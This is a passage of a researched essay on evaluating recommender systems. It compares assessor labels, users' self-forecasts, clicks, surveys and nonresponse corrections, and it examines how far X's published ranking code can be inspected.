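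On another measure of agreement, 17 of the 18 questions scored zero, which Müller and colleagues attribute to some workers being consistently harsher than others. This explanation seems doubtful because the measure that gave 0.30 also treats differences in harshness as error, so the zeros may instead come from how they fitted the model. Differences in harshness are easy to handle by having the same raters judge both systems being compared. The larger gap in the study is that nobody asked the people in the conversations what they had thought, so the workers' averages could be wrong even if they were stable.

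The tau of 0.77 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Six recommenders make only 15 pairs, so 0.77 means about two pairs changed order, and 0.28 means about five did. One of the six picked films at random and would rank near the bottom under almost any sensible labels. The assessors and users labelled the same films, and all other films counted as disliked, so the two rankings would probably agree somewhat even if the assessors had guessed blindly. The historical test used only five ratings per user, for different films, so some of its disadvantage comes from having fewer labels rather than worse ones.

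The conditions were also favourable, since participants spent two hours each on average and the assessors could read the users' own explanations of their ratings. A platform usually has only a log of what someone watched and for how long. The study makes it plausible that external assessors can rank recommenders, but 16 users are too few to estimate how often their rankings would be correct.

### When the recommender predicts better than the rater

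People may be worse at predicting what someone else would want than the system they are supposed to check. Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (*Who predicts better?*, 2008) asked active MovieLens members to predict another member's ratings from that member's profile. The site's recommender was more accurate on average, although some people beat it.

Knowing the other person well may not help a rater much. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a recommender with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The recommender did better than strangers, friends and family. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, some of them spouses or close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, an online summary.

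The older *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* (2001) found the opposite, with users' friends consistently giving better recommendations than six book and film sites. Recommenders have improved since then, but the task was also different. The friends could suggest whatever they liked, while Yeomans's participants had to predict reactions to a fixed set of jokes. Someone who can name three books you would love may still be bad at guessing what you would think of 30 books somebody else picked. The friends' suggestions also mostly reminded people of interests they already had, while the sites more often recommended something new.

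Raters are still useful for evaluation. A recommender's own predictions, however accurate, can't be used to test its top ten, because they always rank those ten items as the best possible choice. A less accurate rater can expose the recommender's mistakes if the rater doesn't make the same ones.

Raters may be most useful for people with unusual taste. *A Crowd of Your Own* (Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in the study by Krishnan and colleagues did better than the MovieLens recommender on some unusual or eclectic profiles. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) likewise takes the study to show that even complete strangers can outperform a recommender for such users. MovieLens probably did worse on these profiles because it relied on the ratings of similar members, and people with unusual taste have few similar members. Current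 recommenders use much more data, so the raters' advantage may have shrunk since 2008.

### Matching raters to users

An assessor doesn't have to guess at all. Organisciak and colleagues compared two ways of using paid crowd workers to predict someone's ratings. In one, workers saw ten of the person's ratings and guessed the others. In the other, workers rated items for themselves, and the researchers took the ratings of whichever worker had agreed most closely with the person on 20 test items. The items were photographs of 100 salt and pepper shakers and of 100 restaurant dishes from each of two cities. These are the root-mean-square errors on a five-point scale:

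| Source of the prediction | Salt shakers | Boston food | Seattle food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any worker's own rating | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Best match among 5 workers | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Best match among 10 workers | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| One worker's guess | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Average of 5 workers' guesses | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.28 |

For food, a single worker's guess at a person's rating was no better than a random worker's own rating, while matching worked much better. For salt shakers, guessing worked better than matching. Organisciak and colleagues suggest that taste in salt shakers depends mostly on visual style, which a stranger can see from a few examples, while taste in food depends on things the examples don't reveal. Matching can still work for food because a matched worker only has to like the same dishes as the person, without understanding why the person likes them.

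Matched ratings can also be reused for other people, whereas a guess about one person's taste cannot. However, finding a match means paying five or ten workers to rate the test items in order to keep one. Combining the two methods doesn't seem to help. Organisciak and colleagues report that Krishnan and colleagues found people with similar taste to the target were no better at guessing. The guessing results come from only four target people per set of photographs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

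Raters have an easier job when the person has written down what they want. For *POINTREC*, Afzali, Drzewiecki and Balog (2021) collected 112 requests from Reddit and Yahoo! Answers for places to go, and had crowd workers judge suggestions against them. One person wanted to take a grumpy father out for a birthday meal within walking distance of Charing Cross, with no loud music, preferably good ale, and at a price that wouldn't "cost an arm and leg". A stranger can check most of these requirements, but people rarely write down this much detail before opening a video app.

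### How well do people know their own taste?

All these studies treat the user's own answer as the truth, but users often haven't tried the item either. Many labels in Smucker and Chamani's collection came from users who hadn't, and Lu's users had only a description to go on for any film they hadn't seen.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts of their own film ratings with the ratings they later gave. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts but made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

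The forecasts were good. They were neither too high nor too low on average, and their average error was 0.61 stars. Their correlation with the later ratings was 0.69, against 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for three recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained themselves. When a member later gave two films different ratings, the member's forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time. MovieLens's predictions did so 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The trained recommenders scored 64% to 67%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the members' 72%.

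This fits with the studies in which recommenders beat people, because those people were predicting someone else's taste. A person may know that a trailer didn't interest them, or that they love a director whose films they never rated, and neither fact is in the data. Adding the person's forecast to all the information the recommenders had cut the squared error by 26%. The gain came from the forecast for the film in question, since summaries of the same person's earlier forecasts for other films added almost nothing.

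Positivity bias could still distort the comparison. Members went on to rate 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the kinds of film that members rarely went on to rate. The forecasts still did better, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.53 for the best-known type of trained model. This weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could measure, so nobody knows how members would have felt about the films they avoided.

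The advantage disappeared for films that some members said they had not seen but had in fact rated, usually years before. The recommenders did as well as the members or slightly better on these films, which were mostly older and had far more ratings. The results also may not carry over to short-video apps, because films come with trailers, reviews and famous actors, while a ten-second video by an unknown creator gives people much less to base a forecast on.

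### Numbers on the screen change the answer

A rating can also depend on what the rater has just seen. Cosley and colleagues found in a 2003 experiment that people shift their ratings towards the predictions they are shown. Konstan and Terveen (2021) point out in *Human-centered recommender systems* that a wrong prediction can therefore spread instead of correcting itself. If a site shows 4.5 stars for a mediocre film, some users rate it higher than they otherwise would. The site then trains on those ratings, which make its prediction look more accurate than it was.

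Recommending a film can have a similar effect before people watch it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. They found that recommendations change what people believe about films they have not seen, and that these beliefs help explain what they watch.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by hiding scores and not telling raters which system chose an item. Lu and colleagues removed average ratings and other people's reviews from the film pages for this reason. Chen and colleagues could not control what members had seen elsewhere on the site, so they looked for signs of copying. Members' forecasts equalled MovieLens's rounded predictions 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when each member's forecasts and predictions were paired at random. The small difference suggests that members rarely copied the predictions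 outright, though the predictions may still have influenced them.

### The same person, asked twice

People don't always give the same item the same rating on different occasions. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this noise in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. Chen and colleagues looked at 1,444 films that MovieLens members had rated twice on a ten-step scale, typically three years apart. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, and their correlation was 0.86. Konstan and Terveen report a correlation of 0.83 for ratings made six weeks apart in an early video recommender.

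Noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error that any algorithm could be expected to reach. Suppose each rating is the person's stable opinion plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. A system that knew everyone's stable opinion perfectly would still have a root-mean-square error of σ. Researchers can estimate σ by asking people to rate things again, because the difference between two ratings of the same item has a standard deviation of

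$$\sigma_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, then σ is about 0.5, and a recommender with an error of 0.5 can't do any better on that test.

Predictions could correlate with ratings more strongly than 0.83, the upper limit that the early video study took from its repeat ratings. Both of the ratings it compared were noisy, while a perfect prediction would have no noise of its own. Under the same assumptions, a perfect prediction's correlation with a single rating could reach the square root of 0.83, which is 0.91. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they call the agreement between repeat ratings "a reference, not a ceiling". The true limit may be lower than 0.91 if some people remember their first rating and repeat it, because that makes them look more consistent than they are.

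The external assessors in Lu's study reached a correlation of 0.36, far below a limit of this kind. Most of their error came from not knowing the user, so asking users to rate everything twice would not have helped the assessors much. Noise matters more when people judge for themselves. Konstan and Terveen report related work by Amatriain and colleagues, who found that asking users to rate some items again can be more useful than asking about new ones.

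### Judging a whole list

The labels discussed so far each cover one item, but users see several items together. Suppose someone wants a thriller on 60% of evenings and a comedy on the other 40%. A list of five thrillers has a 60% chance of containing something suitable, and each film on it is suitable 60% of the time. Replacing two of the thrillers with comedies lowers the average film's chance of being suitable to 52%, but the list now has something suitable every evening. Precision and nDCG, which add up labels for single items, would both score the five thrillers higher.

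According to Konstan and Terveen, Ziegler and colleagues found in 2005 that people rated varied lists higher than less varied ones, even though they rated the individual items lower. Konstan and Terveen also describe a 2016 study by Willemsen and colleagues in which more varied lists made choosing easier and left people more satisfied with their choice. People did not always choose the item with the highest predicted score.

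Raters can compare whole lists directly. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014), users compared recommenders and picked one to use in future. Variety increased satisfaction and novelty reduced it, and satisfaction predicted which recommender users picked. The novelty result is a reason not to treat unfamiliar recommendations as good in themselves.

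Novelty is particularly hard for external assessors to judge because they usually can't tell what the user already knows. John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, used to joke that he could build a very successful supermarket recommender from a printed sign saying "buy bananas and bread". An assessor would correctly label both as things the shopper wants, but only the shopper would know that the sign hadn't helped.

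Labels for whole lists are also hard to reuse. A recommender can make about 37 quadrillion different ordered lists of ten from a pool of 50 films. Fifty item labels are enough to score all of them, but a judgment of one list is little help in scoring another that shares half its films. Evaluators who care about repetition can measure some of it without raters, for instance by counting how many films on a list belong to the same series, and use list comparisons only for the final choice between two systems.

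Asking raters to score a list separately for accuracy, variety and other qualities may be less informative than it seems. In the study by Müller and colleagues, crowd workers gave such similar answers about satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the recommender that the questions seem to have measured one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. Novelty was one of the few qualities they judged separately. If raters judge lists the way they judge conversations, their answers to several questions about a list may also reflect one overall impression.

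## Do human ratings agree with clicks and with later satisfaction?

A platform can compare what people say about a recommendation with what they do about it. Suppose an online shop shows a rowing machine and a set of resistance bands on its homepage, 10,000 times each, with these (invented) results:

| Measure | Rowing machine | Resistance bands |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 800 | 300 |
| Orders | 40 | 60 |
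| Satisfied, in an optional survey a week after delivery | 12 of 15 answers | 14 of 20 answers |
| Glad they bought it, when the shop reaches every buyer six months later | 10 of 40 | 45 of 60 |

The rowing machine gets more clicks and does better in the survey, while the bands get more orders and do better after six months. All these figures are correct. The photo of the machine makes people curious, and many click only to find out what it costs. Those who buy one intend to use it, and most of those who answer the survey after a week are still enthusiastic, but by the summer most of the machines are unused.

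The six-month answer is a considered judgment, because buyers have had time to see how the purchase turned out. However, it comes late, and only buyers can give it, so the shop learns nothing from people who would have been glad to have the bands but scrolled past them.

### Products that raters call ideal

Outside raters provide another kind of label. *On Application of Learning to Rank for E-Commerce Search* (Karmaker Santu, Sondhi and Zhai, 2017) used search logs and a catalogue of five million products from Walmart's website. The researchers showed crowd workers a search query with a product's image, title and price, and asked them to grade the product from 0 (not relevant) to 4 (ideal). Then, for only the products graded 4, they looked up how many clicks each had received from shoppers who typed that query.

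| Query | Ideal products with no clicks | Ideal products with 5 or more clicks | Median showings in the top two places (no clicks / 5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrogena | 44 | 16 | 104.5 / 999.5 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 28 | 13 | 56.5 / 620 |
| Monster High dolls | 13 | 24 | 231 / 1,806.5 |
| Water bottles | 8 | 13 | 38 / 1,580 |
| Outdoor furniture | 8 | 8 | 120.5 / 841 |

Karmaker Santu and colleagues conclude that crowd workers cannot supply reliable labels for product search. They argue that, to a rater, hundreds of laptops match the query "14 inch laptop" equally well, while buyers also care about brand, battery and warranty.

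The explanation is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it compares click counts and the unclicked products were shown far less often. A product that one shopper in 200 would click has a 59% chance of receiving no clicks in 104 showings. Some of the differences are probably real, since one "ideal" Neutrogena product had no clicks in 982 showings in the top two places. With a click rate of one in 200, that would happen less than 1% of the time. A fair test would have compared click rates for products with similar numbers of showings.

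Crowd workers can still spot a phone in the results of a search for phone cases, but they are much less useful for ranking fifty suitable cases.

The same researchers also compared different kinds of behaviour. They trained ranking models on click rate (clicks per showing), order rate (orders per showing), revenue per showing, and basket ratio (additions to the basket per click), then tested each model on all four. Models trained on order rate did best or about as well as the best on every test, and models trained on basket ratio did worst. The researchers advise starting with clicks, which are plentiful, and switching to orders once there are enough. That would help the shop with the rowing machine, but these tests all use shoppers' behaviour as the standard, so none of them could detect that most of the machine's buyers regretted the purchase.

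### Offline tests, users and live clicks

Most published comparisons of recommenders test them on past ratings hidden from the system, rather than on orders or raters' labels. *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* (Rossetti, Stella and Zanker, 2016) checked this method against the opinions of the people who gave the ratings.

Rossetti and colleagues report that an offline test's ranking of four recommendation algorithms "clearly contradicts" the ranking based on participants' answers. According to Smucker and Chamani, who ran a similar study, students browsed a collection of films and rated some of them, and the four algorithms made recommendations for each of the 100 participants. The offline test hid one of a participant's ratings and used the rest. For the second test, participants read summaries of the top five films in each algorithm's list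 and answered whether they knew each film, whether they had seen it and how interested they were in watching it.

Both tests used the same people, so the contradiction can't be explained by two groups having different tastes. But with only four algorithms, a few reversals are enough to produce one. An offline test can also pick the right winner, as it did in Smucker and Chamani's study, but its scores don't show whether it has. Neither study followed people until they had watched the films, though the MovieLens members in Chen's study were fairly good at predicting their own later ratings.

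Live tests that count only clicks do not settle the matter. In *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, Beel and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of recommending research papers, first offline and then on real users, and found that the results often contradicted each other. They take this as a reason to distrust offline tests. But their live test measured click-through rate, which is almost three times as high for the rowing machine as for the bands. When hidden ratings and clicks disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to what users want, but the disagreement does not show which.

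### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X, recruited through a crowd-working site in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while an overlay hid the page. Twitter chose these tweets by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets. For comparison, the researchers simultaneously fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

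Participants then answered questions about each of the roughly 20 tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets.

| Question | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Do you want tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
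| Do you want tweets like this? (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Is the author angry? | +0.47 |
| Does the tweet make you angry? | +0.27 |
| Does the tweet make you happy? | +0.12 |
| Is the author hostile to the other political side? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| How do you now feel about the other side? (political tweets) | −0.17 |

A difference of 0.06 is very small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would beat a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, time spent therefore favoured the engagement feed, while stated preference slightly favoured the chronological feed, which has no ranking model. This comparison combines two groups of people, because Milli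 and colleagues did not measure how long their own participants spent on each feed.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may still prefer tweets that agree with them even when they stop to think about what they want.

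The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Compared with Twitter users in a national survey, the participants were younger (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). Going through 20 tweets in a row may have tired them, and the feeds come from a single moment. The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so it is a poor guide to what a platform could do with its whole catalogue. In a longer, two-month experiment with weekly surveys, a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very prolific posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026).

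Some kinds of engagement match people's stated values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts they saw. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, while posts that X's algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies had almost no relation to them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans).

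People often reply to things they object to, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. That would explain why the algorithm promotes posts that clash with users' values. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the engagement data covers just 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

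### Teaching a ranking model from survey answers

Platforms can also use survey answers to change what the ranking model optimizes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company does this for Facebook's short videos.

1. Each day the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and thousands of them do so daily.
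2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for the sampling and for people who don't respond, and reduce each answer to a yes or a no.
3. They train a small model to predict the yes or no. Its main inputs are predictions that the large ranking model already makes about how the user will react to the video.
4. The small model's output becomes one more term in the formula that orders the videos. A high predicted match gives a video a modest boost, and a low one demotes it.

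The third step extends a few thousand survey answers to all users. The large model already produces predictions for every user-item pair it scores, so the small model doesn't have to learn each person's taste from the survey, only how the predictions relate to the answers. For example, if videos that people are likely to finish but unlikely to share tend to get low marks, the small model can learn to score them lower, including for users who have never seen a survey. But the small model also misses much of what the large one misses. If two videos have the same inputs, they get the same score, even if the user would love one and hate the other.

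Meta compared the new model with the rules it had previously used to infer interest:

| | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches the model found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is a clear improvement, but when it predicts that a video will match a user's interests, it is wrong more than a third of the time.

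In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These changes were partly expected, since the model was trained on the same question. The 5.2% rise in total engagement is more informative, and suggests that a platform can sometimes improve both measures at once. Meta also reports better retention, meaning more users kept coming back, but gives no figure.

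### Which question predicts that people come back?

The wording of the survey question matters a lot. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, tested three questions on a video feed in 18 countries and collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. One was the question about matching interests. The others were whether the video was worth the user's time and how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The questions appeared at random after videos, including ones the user had skipped.

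They then tried to predict whether each person would be back the next day. A model based on the person's recent activity was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the other two answers made no significant difference. The answers about returning also had little statistical overlap with likes, comments and other engagement, so the platform could not have inferred them from its logs.

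The failure of the interest question is compatible with Meta's success in using it for Reels. One answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether somebody opens the app tomorrow, but a model trained on many such answers can improve the choice of every video in the feed. The success of the question about returning may partly reflect habit, since a person who opens the app on every bus ride may answer "very likely" whatever the video was like.

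When the researchers added predicted answers about returning to the live ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%) and reported content fell by 1.36%. A five-point gain offline came with a barely detectable change in visits. Predicting who will come back is much easier than getting someone to come back who otherwise would not, so an offline gain like this one is a poor basis for promising a live one.

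Evidence about longer periods is scarce. For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) brought together practitioners from several platforms. Multiple platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not, depending on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. The group knew of no clear public evidence on this. Retention is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, for the same reason that the bus passenger's answer is.

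### The people who don't answer

Every survey result so far depends on who chose to respond. MovieLens members ignored almost all of the prompts in Chen's study, and only 15 of the shop's 40 rowing-machine buyers answered after a week. If keen users answer more often than others, the raw average overstates users' satisfaction with the recommendation.

The usual correction is to give each answer a weight of one divided by the chance that this person would answer. If $y_i$ is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the chance of a response, the estimated share of satisfied users is

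$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

Suppose 10 of the 40 buyers are fitness enthusiasts, who all answer and are all satisfied. The other 30 are casual buyers, of whom five answer and two are satisfied. The raw figure is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Each casual buyer's answer has a weight of 6, so the corrected figure is (10 + 12)/(10 + 30), or 55%. The correction also adds noise, since changing just one of the five casual buyers' answers would move the estimate by 15 points.

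In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) apply this method at TikTok. One model predicts who will answer, and a second uses the weights to learn what people think of the videos. Traverse, Potter and colleagues had earlier developed a similar approach at Google (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). The improvement at TikTok was largest for people who seldom respond. Among the quarter of respondents predicted to be least likely to answer, the second model's chance of telling a disliked video from one that wasn't disliked rose from 71% to 86%. In live tests, the share of answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

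Even this test includes only people who answered. The weighting assumes that a reluctant person who responds thinks much like a similar person who doesn't, and it fails if people's opinions affect whether they respond. Casual buyers who feel foolish about the rowing machine may be the ones who delete the email, and weights based on age or past behaviour would not reveal this. Yu and colleagues also admit that some users may tap an answer at random. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting true satisfaction, which seems to overstate their reliability.

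*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz and colleagues, 2019) points out that splitting users at random doesn't remove the problem either, because the new version of a recommender can change who responds. Suppose each version has 100 pleased and 100 displeased users. Under the old version, a tenth of each group answers the survey, so measured satisfaction is 50%. If the new version makes displeased users half as likely to answer, measured satisfaction rises to 67%, although the true share of pleased users is still 50%.

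### Which measure to trust for what

One reason to use behaviour is that logs can supply millions of observations without interrupting anyone. A survey needs about 39,000 answers for each version of the recommender to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfied answers from 50% to 51%, and 3.9 million to detect a rise of a tenth of a point. Economists have also traditionally trusted choices over statements, since people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear and then do something else.

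Collecting more clicks does not remove the effects of impulse, placement or habit, however. If the shop moves the resistance bands to the top of the page, they will get more clicks without anybody liking them more. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field, lists position among several such distortions in logged behaviour. A randomised test can control for placement by treating both versions alike, but it cannot control for impulse, because a version that is better at provoking people will still get more replies.

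Behaviour is therefore the better standard for choosing between two versions that pursue the same sensible goal, especially when the difference is small, and for noticing quickly that something has broken. Orders and reposts are more reliable than clicks and replies. Users' own judgments are better for deciding what the goal should be, including how much weight the ranking formula gives a reply, and for evaluating products or posts that people often regret. A few hundred carefully collected answers can be enough if the gap is as wide as the one between the rowing machine and the bands, provided the evaluators follow up with people who didn't respond at first.

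When the two measures disagree, a platform that earns its money from advertising has an obvious reason to prefer the one that keeps people on the site. Milli and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to giving stated preferences more weight. The Reels result suggests that the conflict is sometimes smaller than it looks, but Meta chose which survey question to use and which results to publish. It would have found it much harder to launch a question that improved users' opinion of their feed but reduced their time on it.

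## What makes a learned recommender hard to inspect?

Ratings, clicks and surveys all measure a recommender's results. Engineers could also try to look inside the model. If the online shop found a rule inside its recommender that offered rowing machines to everyone who had looked at running shoes, it could correct thousands of bad recommendations at once without anyone labelling them. But a learned recommender rarely contains anything as easy to read as such a rule. X is a useful example because it has published far more of its recommender than other large social networks.

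### Numbers that nobody named

X's model, Phoenix, retrieves posts with the two-tower method. It scores each post with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching places in the user's list and the post's list and adds up the results. Suppose the user's list is (0.8, 0.6) and a post's list is (1, 0). The score is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8$$

This score is high, because the model scales the lists so that no score can exceed 1. The whole score comes from the first number. Training alone set that number's value, and no engineer gave it a meaning, though it may stand for football.

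The individual numbers in a list need not mean anything. Suppose an engineer replaces every list (*a*, *b*) with (0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*), which rotates them all by the same angle. The user's list becomes (0.96, −0.28) and the post's becomes (0.6, −0.8). The score is still 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.8. Every other score also stays the same, so the recommender retrieves the same posts, but 28% of this score now comes from the second number. An explanation that treated the first number as "football" would therefore change even though the recommender behaves as it did before.

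Real lists are much longer, and X builds them from table rows that different posts share. In the small model it released in May 2026, a formula uses each post's ID to pick two rows from a table of a million, and the model combines their contents. Twitter handled roughly 500 million posts a day, according to a company post quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). With a table of that size, hundreds of posts from a single day would share each row.

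The ranking model uses IDs and records of past engagement, not the content of posts, according to an engineer's reading of the code (Bessi (2026), in *xAI*). Separate classifiers check the content for spam and other violations. A rater who tries to explain a post's ranking by its wording may therefore be studying something the ranking model never received.

### Posts that never reach the ranker

The demonstration that X published with the small model retrieves 200 of about 537,000 sports posts for the ranker and discards the other 99.96%. The only score a discarded post gets is a dot product, which the program has no need to keep.

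An engineer with a saved copy of the model could calculate a missing post's score later, but someone would first have to suspect that the particular post was missing. The score would show that the post fell short, but not why. The live system can also miss a post whose score was high enough. According to *Phoenix*, X's guide to the model, it uses approximate search, which saves time by not comparing the user with every post.

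Bessi found at least three retrieval services in the May code, and X labels each surviving candidate with the service that retrieved it. These labels help engineers trace the source of a bad recommendation, but they don't help explain why a good one is missing.

### One score from many predictions

X combines the ranker's predictions with a weighted sum like Instagram's. It published its current weights on 13 August 2026. These are some of those listed by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*:

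| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and so does a 1% chance of a reply. A pleasant post and an infuriating one can therefore get the same score. This source of opacity is the easiest to remove, because engineers can keep the separate predictions, which X's demonstration prints.

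Weights are also easy to misread. Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a clarification the next day. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

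Several readable rules then adjust the score. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. With the formula Bessi found and the settings X published in August, an author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Another rule moves some posts by little-known authors towards 15th or 16th place. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but not how the model arrived at its earlier estimate that this user has a 1% chance of replying.

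### A model that keeps changing

X trains the live version of Phoenix continuously on new engagement, much of which is a reaction to posts that an earlier version chose. If the model slightly overestimates how much people want to see quarrels, it shows more of them, some users reply, and the next version learns from those replies. It also learns little about the calmer posts it has stopped showing. Inspecting a saved copy of the model won't show how this feedback will change later versions.

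The same loop makes it hard to predict the effect of even a simple rule. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. The effect on views could be smaller or larger than that, as Narayanan (2023) pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because it depends on how users react and how the system responds to them. Only Twitter could run the A/B test that would measure it.

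There is also more than one model to inspect. The May code sends users with little history to a separate version of the ranker and assigns some traffic to experimental versions, so two people who compare their feeds at the same moment may be looking at the output of different models.

### What X published, and when

Twitter's first release of its recommender code, in March 2023, described a system with many named parts. One model predicted whether two users would interact, another calculated each user's reputation, and others grouped users and posts into communities. A neural network called the heavy ranker then scored the posts.

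The system that X released in January 2026 replaced most of this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. It reads a user's past actions and predicts the next ones. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals that engineers had designed by hand. The releases differed in what they left out:

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
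|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on predicted actions | Yes, in a separate file | No | No | Yes |
| Code for training the ranker | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranker | No | No | Small frozen copy | Live model withheld |
| Users' data | No | No | No | No |

X's 2023 and 2026 recommenders differ less than some accounts suggest. In both, a neural network that nobody could interpret made the key predictions. The 2023 formula also used predicted probabilities, as CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explained at the time. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher, mistakenly told Engadget that the old system added up how many likes and replies a post had received (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

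X's recommender still uses hand-made signals. Bessi found code that estimates how much the accounts a viewer follows overlap with those the post's author follows. The model learns how to use such signals, but engineers choose them. X's documentation can also mislead a careful reader. It lists 15 predicted actions, but Bessi counted 22 in the scoring code, and two of its guides give different sizes for the small May model.

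X's reasons for publishing its algorithm deserve some weight. Elon Musk, its owner, admitted in January that the algorithm needed "massive improvements" but argued that the public could at least watch the company struggle with it. When X published its weights and filters in August, it said it wanted people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether a platform was limiting their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). It also began testing a tool that shows users which labels may have reduced the visibility of their account or posts. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders can run some of the systems themselves.

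John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January release gave only a pretence of transparency and made auditing impossible. The later releases answer part of this criticism, because a reader can now check the weights, the filters and the penalty for repeated authors. But Thickstun's main point still holds, which is that more of the decision now happens inside neural networks that X's own engineers do not understand.

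### What reading the code can establish

The August code shows that X gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. Explaining why a given post appeared in someone's feed would also require the live model, the user's history and the version of the ranker that served the request. Twitter withheld its data and trained models in 2023 to protect users' privacy, which is a real constraint, but these may be the most informative parts of the system. Narayanan notes that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

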